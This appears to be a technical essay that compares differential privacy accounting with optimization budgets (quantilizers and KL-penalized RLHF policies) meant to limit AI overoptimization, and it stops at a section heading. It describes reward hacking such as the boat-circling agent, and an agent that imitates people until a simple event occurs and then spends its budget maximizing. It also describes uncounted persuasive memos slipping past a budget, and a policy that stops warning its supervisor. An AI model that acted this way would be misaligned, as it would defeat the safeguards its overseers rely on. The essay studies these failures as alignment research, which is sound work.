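# Where the differential privacy analogy for optimization budgets breaks down

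## What differential privacy bounds and what an optimization budget would bound

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what the publications can reveal about any one of them. Each release uses up part of a fixed budget, and the party that holds the data stops answering when the budget runs out. The definition dates from 2006, and *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) names the 2020 US census as its most prominent deployment. An optimization budget would apply a similar limit to an AI system. Each decision would use more of the budget the further it departs from some trusted way of acting, and the total over many decisions would be capped.

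Such a cap could be useful because designers can seldom write down everything they want from an AI system (the true utility), so they have it optimize a measurable score instead (the proxy reward). Light optimization of the proxy usually helps, but heavy optimization can go badly wrong. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, cites an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to drive in a small circle, hitting the same bonus repeatedly and never finishing the race. A milder version of this problem occurs in language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which true reward rose as training moved the model away from its starting point, then stalled or fell past some distance. They describe the consensus remedy as keeping the trained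 model within a fixed "divergence budget" of the original.

That budget covers one response at a time, averaged over prompts, and answering more prompts does not use it up. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions in a row, and at each one it is 1 percent more likely than its trusted predecessor to take the step that leads towards a particular outcome. Each change is small, but the whole sequence becomes about 21,000 times as likely (1.01 to the power of 1,000). To catch this, a limit has to apply to the sum across all the decisions. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse.

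Differential privacy theory is largely about how small privacy losses add up, which makes the analogy to an optimization budget easy to draw, but nobody seems to have published the full comparison. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It shows that a common way of restraining an optimized system also protects the privacy of the people whose feedback trained it, but it does not use the mathematics of differential privacy to limit optimization. The comparison here therefore combines results that were mostly developed for other purposes.

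### One noisy count

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) begins with a trusted curator, who holds a database with one row per person, and an analyst, who sends questions and may choose each one based on earlier answers. The analyst is also the person to guard against. If she knows that Mr. X is in a medical database, she can ask how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it. Both counts look harmless, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. Refusing suspicious questions is a poor fix, partly because a refusal can itself reveal information.

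So the curator answers at random, within limits. A mechanism is a randomized procedure that takes in a database and puts out an answer. Neighbouring datasets are two datasets, x and y, that differ in one record. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

In pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any output only by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε. A positive δ is roughly the probability with which the mechanism may break this bound, and it has to be tiny. Dwork and Roth warn against values near one over the number of records, because a mechanism could then satisfy the definition while publishing a few people's records in full. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*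 (Steinke, 2022) gives a δ of one in a million or less as an example.

For a particular output ξ, the privacy loss is

ln( Pr[M(x) = ξ] / Pr[M(y) = ξ] ).

Steinke treats the privacy loss as a measure of evidence. When the loss is zero, the output is equally likely under both datasets, so an observer learns nothing about which one the curator holds. A large positive loss is strong evidence that the curator holds x.

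In the sickle cell example, suppose 100 people in the database carry the trait, including Mr. X, so the count without him is 99. One person can change a count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back, centred on zero) with scale 1/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy. At ε = 0.1 the published figure misses the truth by 10 on average, which matters little in a database of a million. If the curator publishes 104, the probability density there is proportional to e^−0.4 if the true count is 100 and to e^−0.5 if it is 99. The ratio is e^0.1, about 1.105, and no other published figure has a larger one, so Mr. X's presence makes any given figure at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

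Differential privacy bounds the difference that including one person's data can make. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may go up, and differential privacy does not prevent this, since the study would have found the same thing without his data. Dwork and Roth express the bound in terms of utility, which can be any non-negative score for how things turn out for one person. Every outcome is at most e^ε times as likely as it would have been without her data, so her expected score is at most e^ε times what it would have been, and by the same reasoning at least e^−ε times.

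### How losses add up

Under basic composition, if a curator runs k mechanisms on the same data with parameters ε₁ to ε_k, the whole collection is differentially private with parameter ε₁ + … + ε_k, and any deltas add as well. Steinke compares the designer's job to dividing up money, in that a more accurate answer to one question leaves less of the budget for the others. The field calls this bookkeeping privacy accounting. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* distinguishes a privacy odometer, which reports the running total, from a privacy filter, which also blocks further questions once the total reaches the budget. An optimization budget would have to be a filter to enforce a limit.

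Plain addition is pessimistic about long sequences. The total reaches its maximum only if every answer happens to lose as much as it can, all in the same direction, and for k noisy counts Steinke puts the probability of that at 2^−k. Advanced composition takes advantage of this. For k steps that each satisfy pure differential privacy with the same ε, and for any small δ, the combination is (ε_total, δ)-differentially private with

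ε_total = √(2k ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

For small ε, the second term is close to kε². While that term stays small, the total grows with the square root of the number of steps, k. With δ at one in a million, the theorem gives a worse figure than plain addition until k passes about 28. The theorem holds even against an adversary who picks each question, and each pair of databases, after seeing the earlier answers.

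Dwork and Roth consider a person whose data end up in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. To keep his cumulative privacy loss to about 1, except with probability e^−32, each database can use an ε of about 1/800. Basic composition would allow only 1/10,000. An optimizer cannot automatically use the same looser limit, because that limit depends on a condition that some optimized policies break.

### Measuring departure from a reference policy

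A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the trusted or familiar one: the behaviour of human demonstrators, say, or a language model before reward training. When the system takes action a in situation s, the log-ratio is

ln( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ).

The log-ratio of an action's probabilities under the optimized and reference policies has the same formula as privacy loss, with two policies in place of two datasets. If the optimized policy takes an action twice as often as the reference policy, the log-ratio is ln 2, or about 0.69.

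A budget needs one number per decision, and the two obvious choices are max-divergence and KL divergence. Max-divergence is the largest log-ratio over all actions. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the actions the optimized policy takes, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Privacy research uses both. Pure differential privacy means that max-divergence is at most ε, in both directions, between the outputs on any two neighbouring datasets, and Sarwate and colleagues identify KL divergence as the mean of the privacy loss. The two numbers can be very different. For example, if the reference policy takes a risky action 1 percent of the time, the optimized policy takes it 2 percent of the time, and both otherwise take a single safe action, max-divergence is 0.69 and KL divergence is 0.004.

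KL divergence has a property that suits a budget over many decisions. Let the system act T times, with the world responding in between. Given the same history, the world's responses have the same probabilities whichever policy is acting, so they cancel out of the ratio. What remains is a sum: the log-ratio of the whole history is the total of the log-ratios of the single actions. Averaging both sides gives the chain rule,

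KL(whole history) = Σ_t E_π[ KL( π(· | h_t) ‖ π₀(· | h_t) ) ],

where t runs over the decisions and h_t is everything that happened before decision t. The equality is exact, and it does not require the decisions to be independent. Max-divergences add too, but only as an upper bound, since the worst action at each step need not all occur in one history.

Aouad and colleagues use the chain rule to bound how much a policy can raise expected true reward with a budget of K nats. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses without any information about them. No policy within K nats can raise expected true reward by more than σ√(2K), so the limit is 2σ for two nats and 4σ for eight. A related square-root law appeared earlier in work on adaptive data analysis.

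The data behind the proxy set a second ceiling on the gain. If people have compared M pairs of responses, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however large the divergence. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow roughly as ln(pM), because a smaller budget forgoes gains the data could support and a larger one risks overoptimizing the proxy. The definition of differential privacy does not determine a value of ε in this way. However, the result assumes a stylized model and a budget that covers a single choice.

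### Quantilizers and KL-penalized policies

The best policy under a budget depends on which divergence the budget caps. For max-divergence, it is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. In the abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor describes the kind of agent she wanted an alternative to, one that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

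A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their probability under that policy. With q = 0.1, it samples from the top tenth of the reference policy's distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

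No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, and Taylor's guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be a cost, never negative, that the proxy reward leaves out. Writing Q for the quantilizer,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) · E_π₀[c].

If the reference policy's hidden costs average £100 a decision, those of a 0.1-quantilizer average at most £1,000, even if nobody knows which actions carry the cost. This is Dwork and Roth's utility argument with ln(1/q) in place of ε, except that it limits only how much an action's probability can rise. The probability can fall to zero, because a quantilizer never takes actions below its cut-off.

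Taylor also showed that quantilizing obtains the most proxy reward possible under a ceiling on how much likelier any action may become, a result explained in *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Carey finds that the cost guarantee needs an upper limit on whatever the proxy leaves out. With no upper or lower limit, imitating the reference policy is the only strategy with any guarantee. This is because the reference policy may do large hidden harm and large hidden good that balance out on average, and an optimizer can keep the harm while dropping the good.

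If the budget counts KL divergence, the best policy has a different shape. Let r(a) be the proxy reward and η the price of one nat. The policy that maximizes E_π[r] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL-penalized policy,

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/η ).

The penalized objective is the proxy reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A large coefficient keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy, and a small one lets it move further away to gain proxy reward. The optimal policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, because a policy with more reward would score higher on the objective. Developers use this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.

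Zhang and colleagues observe that the formula nearly matches the exponential mechanism, a privacy method from 2007. That mechanism picks an output with probability proportional to exp(εu/2Δ), where u is the output's score and Δ is the most that one person's record can change any score. The two formulas coincide when the reference policy is uniform and η is 2Δ/ε, so a heavy penalty on departure from the reference amounts to a strict privacy guarantee. But the guarantee limits how much the resulting policy can differ between neighbouring sets of feedback, whereas an optimization budget limits how far the trained policy can move from its reference.

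The formula also gives a bound for that second comparison, which we derive here. If the proxy reward lies between 0 and R, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one lies between 1 and e^(R/η), so every log-ratio lies between −R/η and R/η. With R = 1 and η = 2, no action becomes more than 1.65 times or less than 0.61 times as likely. A KL-penalized policy with a bounded reward therefore meets a cap on max-divergence in both directions, whereas a quantilizer with q below 1 does not.

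### The correspondence

An empty cell in the table means that the definitions supply no counterpart.

| Differential privacy | Optimization budget |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Decision (a random draw from the policy) |
| Output distributions on datasets x and y | Optimized policy and reference policy |
| Privacy loss of an output | Log-ratio of an action |
| ε | Cap on the log-ratio of one decision |
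| Total ε over all releases | Total divergence over all decisions |
| Composition theorems | Sum of the caps; chain rule for KL divergence |
| Post-processing of an answer | Consequences of an action |
| Analyst | Optimizer |
| Neighbouring datasets | |
| Sensitivity (the most that one record can change a score) | |
| Curator | |
| | True utility, as distinct from the proxy reward |

The formulas match well, and the gaps are mostly in what gives the formulas their meaning. The curator's counterpart is blank because neither the quantilizer nor the KL-penalized policy includes a separate party who adds the noise and tracks the budget, although somebody would have to run an optimization budget. Among the rows with both cells filled, the analyst and the optimizer are the loosest match, because an optimizer sets the probabilities itself, while an analyst asks questions and someone else sets the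 probabilities of the answers.

Post-processing, however, carries over exactly. Once the curator has released an answer, nothing anyone computes from it can increase the privacy loss. As Dwork and Roth put it, the analyst gains nothing by "sitting in a corner and thinking". If the later computation is deterministic, any given result occurs exactly when the released answer is one of those that lead to it, and the definition of differential privacy already bounds the probability of every set of answers. A random computation is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the bound holds for each.

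The same reasoning applies if we replace the answer with the system's actions and the processing with the world's response to them. Orders reach the market, prices move, and other traders react. However complicated this response is, it is a randomized function of the actions. So if the log-ratio of the whole sequence of actions can never exceed B, no consequence is more than e^B times as likely as it would have been under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy would set off a market crash with probability 1 in 100,000. With B = ln 10, or about 2.3, the optimized policy would set one off with probability at most 1 in 10,000, even if whoever chose B did not foresee the crash or understand how trades cause it.

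For KL divergence, the same conclusion follows from the chain rule if the consequence is treated as one more step after the actions. Given the actions, the consequence has the same distribution under both policies, so it adds nothing to the total divergence. Dropping the actions and keeping only the consequence cannot increase the divergence, because the term removed is also a KL divergence and cannot be negative.

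All of this assumes that the budget counts every action through which the system affects the world, just as differential privacy assumes that the analyst has no other access to the data. If a trading system keeps its orders within budget but also sends its human colleagues persuasive memos that aren't counted, the budget doesn't limit how much the memos can raise the probability of a crash.

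## Definitions compared: no counterpart to neighbouring datasets

The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, while the definition of an optimization budget covers only one pair, the optimized policy and a reference policy. This difference matters because neighbouring datasets serve four purposes in differential privacy, and a budget has to achieve each of them another way or go without it.

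### What neighbouring datasets do

The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the data being accurate. Suppose the clerks who compiled the medical database in the sickle cell example got half the diagnoses wrong. The published counts would be wrong too, but the guarantee to Mr. X would still hold, since it only concerns the difference his record makes. An optimization budget, however, gives much less protection if the reference policy is bad. The budget of ln 10 in the market-crash example keeps crashes rare only because the reference policy seldom causes them. If the reference policy caused a crash 1 time in 10, the same budget would allow the optimized policy to cause a crash every time.

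*Differentially Private Distance Query with Asymmetric Noise* (2025) describes individual differential privacy, a weakened form whose guarantee covers only comparisons between the dataset the curator actually holds and all of its neighbours. This form falls between standard differential privacy and an optimization budget because it fixes one side of the comparison, while an optimization budget fixes both.

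Neighbours also define what the guarantee protects. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) splits the definition of neighbours into two choices. The privacy unit determines what counts as one record, and adjacency determines whether neighbours differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. If someone contributes 50 records and the unit is a single record, the bound on what the output reveals about that person is 50ε, not ε. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) gives the example of a business database, where the unit could be a company, an employee or a transaction, and warns that a poor choice can produce a guarantee in name only. Adjacency matters too. Zhang and colleagues note that a procedure with parameter ε under add-or-remove adjacency may have parameter 2ε under replacement.

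A cap of ln 10 on the log-ratio has no such unit. It applies to all outcomes alike, which is useful when nobody has foreseen the harmful one, but it doesn't indicate whose risk should determine whether ln 10 is too much. In privacy research on reinforcement learning, the unit is a person who supplies data. In *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026), neighbouring inputs differ in one user's record, which covers how she would respond to every possible sequence of actions and how her rewards are chosen. Replacing her record changes what the system learns from, but it doesn't provide a second policy to use as a reference.

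The neighbour relation also determines how much noise is enough. Sensitivity is the most a result can change between neighbouring datasets. It is 1 for a count and 1/n for an average of n numbers between 0 and 1, with one number replaced. Dividing the sensitivity by ε gives the scale of the Laplace noise, so the curator can calculate the noise from the question and ε, without guessing what the analyst will do with the answer. No comparable calculation gives the q of a quantilizer or the η of a KL-penalized policy. The closest is Aouad and colleagues' rule, which ties the budget to the amount of comparison data, but it assumes a particular statistical model of true rewards, whereas sensitivity is a worst case over all datasets.

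Finally, the neighbour relation is symmetric. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that an observer trying to work out which of two neighbouring datasets the curator holds can treat either one as the null hypothesis. So pure differential privacy limits how much more or less likely an output can become.

A quantilizer has only the upper limit. Suppose the reference policy warns a human supervisor about half of its unusual trades. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may never warn the supervisor, because trades without a warning make up more than a tenth of the reference policy's probability. A two-sided cap of ln 10 would force it to warn the supervisor at least 5 percent of the time. The upper limit protects a safeguard better when the reference policy almost always applies it. If the reference policy omits the warning 1 percent of the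 time, the quantilizer can omit it at most 10 percent of the time.

Copyright researchers have already tried replacing neighbours with a reference that the designer picks. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proposes a standard called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work, the designer picks a "safe" model trained without access to it, and the generative model must stay within k bits of the safe model on every prompt. If the measure is max-divergence, the generative model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to infringe. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) points out that differential privacy allows only one kind of safe model, the same algorithm trained on a neighbouring sample without the work, whereas near access-freeness lets the designer choose.

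This freedom weakens the protection. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. An optimization budget is even looser because it doesn't require a separate comparison for every protected work, as near access-freeness does.

A definition of an optimization budget might still include neighbours. The plausible candidates are a reward learned from data with one label changed, a slightly different reward function, and the world without the agent.

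### A reward learned from data with one label changed

In RLHF, developers fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a KL-penalized policy on it. Zhang and colleagues treat the preference data D as the input and one action sampled from the trained policy as the output. They prove that the privacy guarantee of the exponential mechanism holds with any reference policy, not just a uniform one. If replacing D with a neighbouring dataset changes any action's reward by at most Δr, one sampled action is 2Δr/η-differentially private.

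The proof divides the probability of an action under D by its probability under a neighbour D′. The reference probability π₀(a) cancels, which leaves the product of two ratios. The first is the ratio of the two values of exp(r(a)/η), which is at most e^(Δr/η). The second is the ratio of the constants that make the probabilities sum to one. Each constant is a sum over actions, and each term in one sum is at most e^(Δr/η) times its counterpart in the other, so the ratio of the sums is also at most e^(Δr/η). The product is therefore at most e^(2Δr/η).

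The cancellation makes the result general, but it also means the result cannot show that the policy is safe. The value of ε is the same whether π₀ trades carefully or repeatedly crashes the market.

A strong guarantee requires a small Δr, which takes plenty of data. With a fixed set of options, ε is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations of the least-tried option. Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimated rewards of options with hardly any data. This makes the policy so unlikely to choose those options that their high sensitivity affects only δ, the small probability of failure. For RLHF, they assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover every direction in the feature space. Then ε is proportional to 1/(nη) for n comparisons. Their RLHF guarantee protects only the labels, on the grounds that the prompts and answers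 are usually public.

Suppose the reward for each action is the average of 1,000 labels between 0 and 1, and η is 0.1. Changing one label moves an average by at most 0.001, so ε is 2 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.02, and no action becomes more than about 2 percent more likely. But if all 1,000 labellers make the same mistake, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones, the averages can be wrong by as much as 1, and the same formula gives ε = 20. The bound then offers no protection, because it allows an action to become e^20 (about 485 million) times as likely.

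The policy can come close to that limit. For example, the reference policy might choose an action once in a million times. If that action is labelled 1 and all others 0, the optimized policy chooses it about 2 percent of the time. If the labels are reversed, the optimized policy chooses it about once in 22 billion times.

More data would not solve this problem. With a million labels, ε for a single label falls to 0.00002. But if a tenth of the labellers share a bias, they can still shift the average by 0.1, however many labels there are. The ε for their shared error is then 2, so the error can make an action 7.4 times as likely.

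Shared errors are a realistic concern. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that developers can introduce bias when they select data, write the guidelines for labellers, or recruit and pay them. Most of the RLHF studies they discuss recruited crowd workers only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia. In those studies, labellers agreed with one another about 70 percent of the time and with the researchers 63 to 77 percent of the time. Averaging removes much of the error if labellers disagree because each makes separate mistakes, but it doesn't remove error caused by a misleading instruction that they all followed.

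Privacy researchers face the same limit. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) observes that protecting only the labels may or may not give people enough privacy, depending on correlations that the definition doesn't cover. Research on private RLHF also treats privacy and quality as separate questions. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies differential privacy to the reward estimate and uses a different quantity to measure how far the resulting policy falls short under the true reward.

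The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues also covers only one sampled action. Under basic composition, the total privacy loss over T actions is bounded by Tε, so the bound for 1,000 actions at ε = 0.02 each is also 20. Earlier methods add noise during training to make the policy itself private, so its owner can sample from it indefinitely without further privacy loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of privacy is weaker and accept this in return for better performance.

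Datasets that differ in one label can be treated as neighbours, and a KL-penalized policy gives a guarantee for this definition. But the guarantee only limits the influence of each single label, and the proxy errors that an optimization budget is meant to contain can be shared by all the labels.

### A slightly different reward function

A second way to define neighbours is to compare reward functions directly, whatever caused them to differ. Privacy researchers do this to stop an observer from working out an agent's private reward from its behaviour. In *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), neighbouring reward functions differ in a single entry, and functions that differ in k entries get weaker protection. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2022) instead allows every entry to differ by up to 1.

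This looks more promising, because one reward function could be the proxy and the other the true utility. The proof from Zhang and colleagues carries over, although they do not use it this way. If the proxy and the true utility never differ by more than κ on any action, then the log-ratio of the probabilities that a policy trained on the proxy and one trained on the true utility assign to any action is at most 2κ/η. With κ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, that is 0.2, so training on the proxy makes no action more than about 22 percent more likely than training on the true utility would.

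However, a budget is hardly necessary when the proxy is this accurate. Even maximizing the proxy without any limit gets within 2κ of the best possible true utility, because the proxy overestimates the chosen action by at most κ and underestimates the best action by at most κ. In the example, the loss is at most 0.02.

In the dangerous cases, by contrast, the proxy is about right for ordinary actions and badly wrong for a few that the reference policy seldom takes, such as driving a boat in circles to collect bonuses. Neighbours that differ in one entry fit this pattern only if that entry can be wrong by the full range of the reward. Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in 1,000 times. The action's true utility is 0, but the proxy scores it at 1 and correctly scores every other action at 0.5. With η = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy takes the bad action 13 percent of the time,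 compared with about 7 times in a million if the proxy scored it correctly.

Getting a useful bound from this neighbour relation would require knowing in advance how wrong the proxy could be. A curator who publishes a count doesn't have this problem, because a count's sensitivity is always 1.

### The world without the agent

Differential privacy can compare the world as it is with a world in which one person's data were never used. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* calls this the cleanest mathematical form of the comparison. The corresponding neighbour for an AI system would be a world without that system. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) develops this idea by imagining a signal that turns the AI on and almost always gets through. The AI has low impact if the world given that the signal got through is "not too dissimilar" from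 the world given that it didn't.

A comparison of actions can't capture this. If the reference policy always does nothing, every other action has probability zero under it, so its log-ratio is infinite, and any finite budget would stop the agent from acting. The comparison has to be between states of the world, which requires a model that predicts what would happen in each case. A privacy curator needs no such model, because the curator chose the noise and can calculate the distribution of the answers with and without Mr. X.

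*Low impact agency* (2023) describes shortcomings in all the main intuitive definitions of a default world. It also notes that any action changes the world in countless trivial ways at the level of atoms, so the designers have to specify which changes matter to people. Some effects, such as those on the weather, are chaotic, so the measure can include only the impact that the agent can predict.

The two comparisons also have different purposes. A count over a million people is about as useful without Mr. X as with him, so the curator can hide his contribution without making the count much less useful. But people build an AI system because they want it to change what happens. Suppose a cure for a disease would appear with probability 1 in 1,000 if the system stayed off. A cap of ln 10 on every outcome would keep that probability at or below 1 in 100 with the system running. The designers could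 exempt good outcomes from the cap, but they would first need a list of them, and they adopted the budget because they couldn't write down everything they wanted.

### A reference policy learned from people

Because an optimization budget has no counterpart to neighbouring datasets, it depends entirely on its reference policy. The trusted party is often a group of people, and nobody can write down the probabilities of their actions. Developers therefore train a model to imitate records of what the people did, and measure departures from that model instead. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this substitution can make the budget ineffective.

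Let τ be the trusted people's policy, β the imitation and π the optimized policy. Training on the records tends to make KL(τ ‖ β) small, because it penalizes the imitation for giving a low probability to anything the people did. The budget keeps KL(π ‖ β) small. But the designers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, which measures how far the optimized policy departs from the people's.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees, for example, that two towns each within 10 miles of a third are within 20 miles of each other. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that KL(π ‖ β) and KL(τ ‖ β) can both be as small as you like while KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite.

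Suppose that human traders never place a certain kind of manipulative order, and that the imitation places one in 1 percent of its decisions. The divergence from the traders to the imitation is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An optimized policy that copies the imitation exactly uses none of its budget, but it places about ten manipulative orders in every 1,000 decisions, and its divergence from the traders is infinite.

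Max-divergence does obey the triangle inequality, and Zhang and colleagues use this. If imperfect training produces a policy whose max-divergence from the ideal one is at most c in both directions, the privacy parameter rises only from ε to ε + 2c. But switching to max-divergence wouldn't help with the manipulative orders, because the imitation's max-divergence from the traders is already infinite.

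Theorem 1 in Cohen and colleagues shows that even an ideal imitation does not fully solve the problem. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable model of how the imitated people might behave. A model whose program is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler models start with more weight. Models that predict the data better than others then gain weight.

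The theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. Let E be an unprecedented event, let U be the proxy reward, and let K stand for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something. Pick any target v below the highest achievable proxy reward. Once E occurs, some policy exceeds v, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the whole remaining period is at most

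L = K(E) + K(U) + K(v × probability of the history so far) + d

bits, where the imitator supplies the probability and d is a small constant. Multiplying by ln 2 converts this to nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser bound than the proof supports.)

For each model in the mixture, the proof builds a variant that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts that the people will pursue the proxy reward as hard as possible. The extra instructions take at most L bits, so the variant starts with at least 2^−L of the original's weight. Data collected before E occurs can't change the ratio between the two weights, because the two models make identical predictions until then. Summing over all the models shows that the imitator puts at least 2^−L of its total weight on the people becoming maximizers once E occurs. Any sequence of actions that a maximizer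 might take is therefore at least 2^−L times as likely under the imitator as under the maximizer, which limits the divergence.

Suppose L is 100 bits, or about 69 nats. Without any optimization, an imitator acting on its own predictions is extremely unlikely to behave like the maximizer. But an optimizer allowed 69 nats can switch to maximizing once E occurs and continue from then on. Over a million decisions, 69 nats averages 0.00007 nats per decision. A limit of 0.01 nats per decision would allow 10,000 nats in total, more than enough. Because the proof limits the log-ratio of every sequence, not just the average, a cap on max-divergence would permit the same behaviour.

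Training the imitator on more data doesn't help much either. The amount of data affects the bound only in that new simple events become harder to find as more of them happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and some future time steps always have short descriptions, such as step one trillion. An agent willing to wait can imitate people until such an event occurs and save its budget for afterwards.

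How worrying this is depends on several assumptions. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal proxy reward is unsafe, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal, and that the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. No real system can carry out Solomonoff induction, which they name as the main limitation of their negative results. They still argue that a failure in such careful reasoning should make us wary of systems that approach it, and they report a language-model experiment that supports parts of the argument. They also show that a budget based on total variation distance, another common measure, can fail even when the reference policy is perfect.

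Differential privacy does not have this weakness. When a curator adds Laplace noise to a count, the guarantee holds even for databases unlike any before, because the curator knows the distribution of the noise and doesn't have to learn it from examples.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from the earlier paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator ranks its models of the people by how well supported they are. Its top set contains every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator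 asks a person what to do.

If one model in the top set is correct, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates how likely the people are to do something, so every log-ratio measured against it is at least as large as the one measured against the people. Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the people (Theorem 4), despite the lack of a triangle inequality. In the trading example, a top set that contains the correct model gives manipulative orders a probability of zero, so no finite budget permits them.

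Theorem 3 shows that if the correct model starts with weight w and α is below δw, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it stays there, the variants behind Theorem 1 are harmless, because the correct model holds the probability down whenever a variant is in the set, and a variant outside the set has no influence.

Taking the minimum also restores something neighbouring datasets provide. A policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is within b nats of every model in the top set, so nobody needs to know which model is correct, although the guarantee still requires that one of them is.

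Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the imitator started with about half a million models of how the agent chooses them. At one point, models in the top set gave a particular recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, and no client ever quit. Clients needed a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in about 4 percent of those.

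The theory guarantees much less than this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking for help at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. Requests become rarer, but they may never stop. The bound on the total grows with the cube of 1/α. For the travel agent, with α at 10^−14 and equal starting weights for all the models, it is about 2 × 10^50. The total over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 in any case, so the bound does not explain the good result in the simulation.

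Choosing α is also difficult because it has to be well below the starting weight of the correct model, which the designers don't know. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can offer no general guidance on estimating that weight. A smaller α makes the imitator more robust, but it also brings more models into the top set, and the imitator requests help more often when those models disagree more. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also concede that in many settings no model will match the people exactly, in which case the theorems don't apply.

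An optimizer that uses the pessimistic imitator as its reference also needs help. In an extreme case, the models disagree so much that every action gets probability zero, and no policy fits within any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the optimizer decline to act, ideally with a person available to take over. They accept that keeping the system close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses human abilities.

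The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. The exact method is computationally intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no experimental results for an optimizer restrained in this way. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the collection covers all relevant possibilities.

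## Theorems on rare events: worst-case against average-case divergence

Even when the reference policy is trustworthy, the protection depends on which divergence the budget caps. Suppose the reference policy causes some disaster with probability one in a million, and the designers allow the optimized policy a budget of 1 nat. If the budget caps max-divergence, the probability can rise to about 2.7 in a million. If it caps KL divergence, the probability can rise to 9.5 percent, about 35,000 times the limit under max-divergence. We calculated these and the other figures for this example ourselves.

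### How far each budget lets the disaster rise

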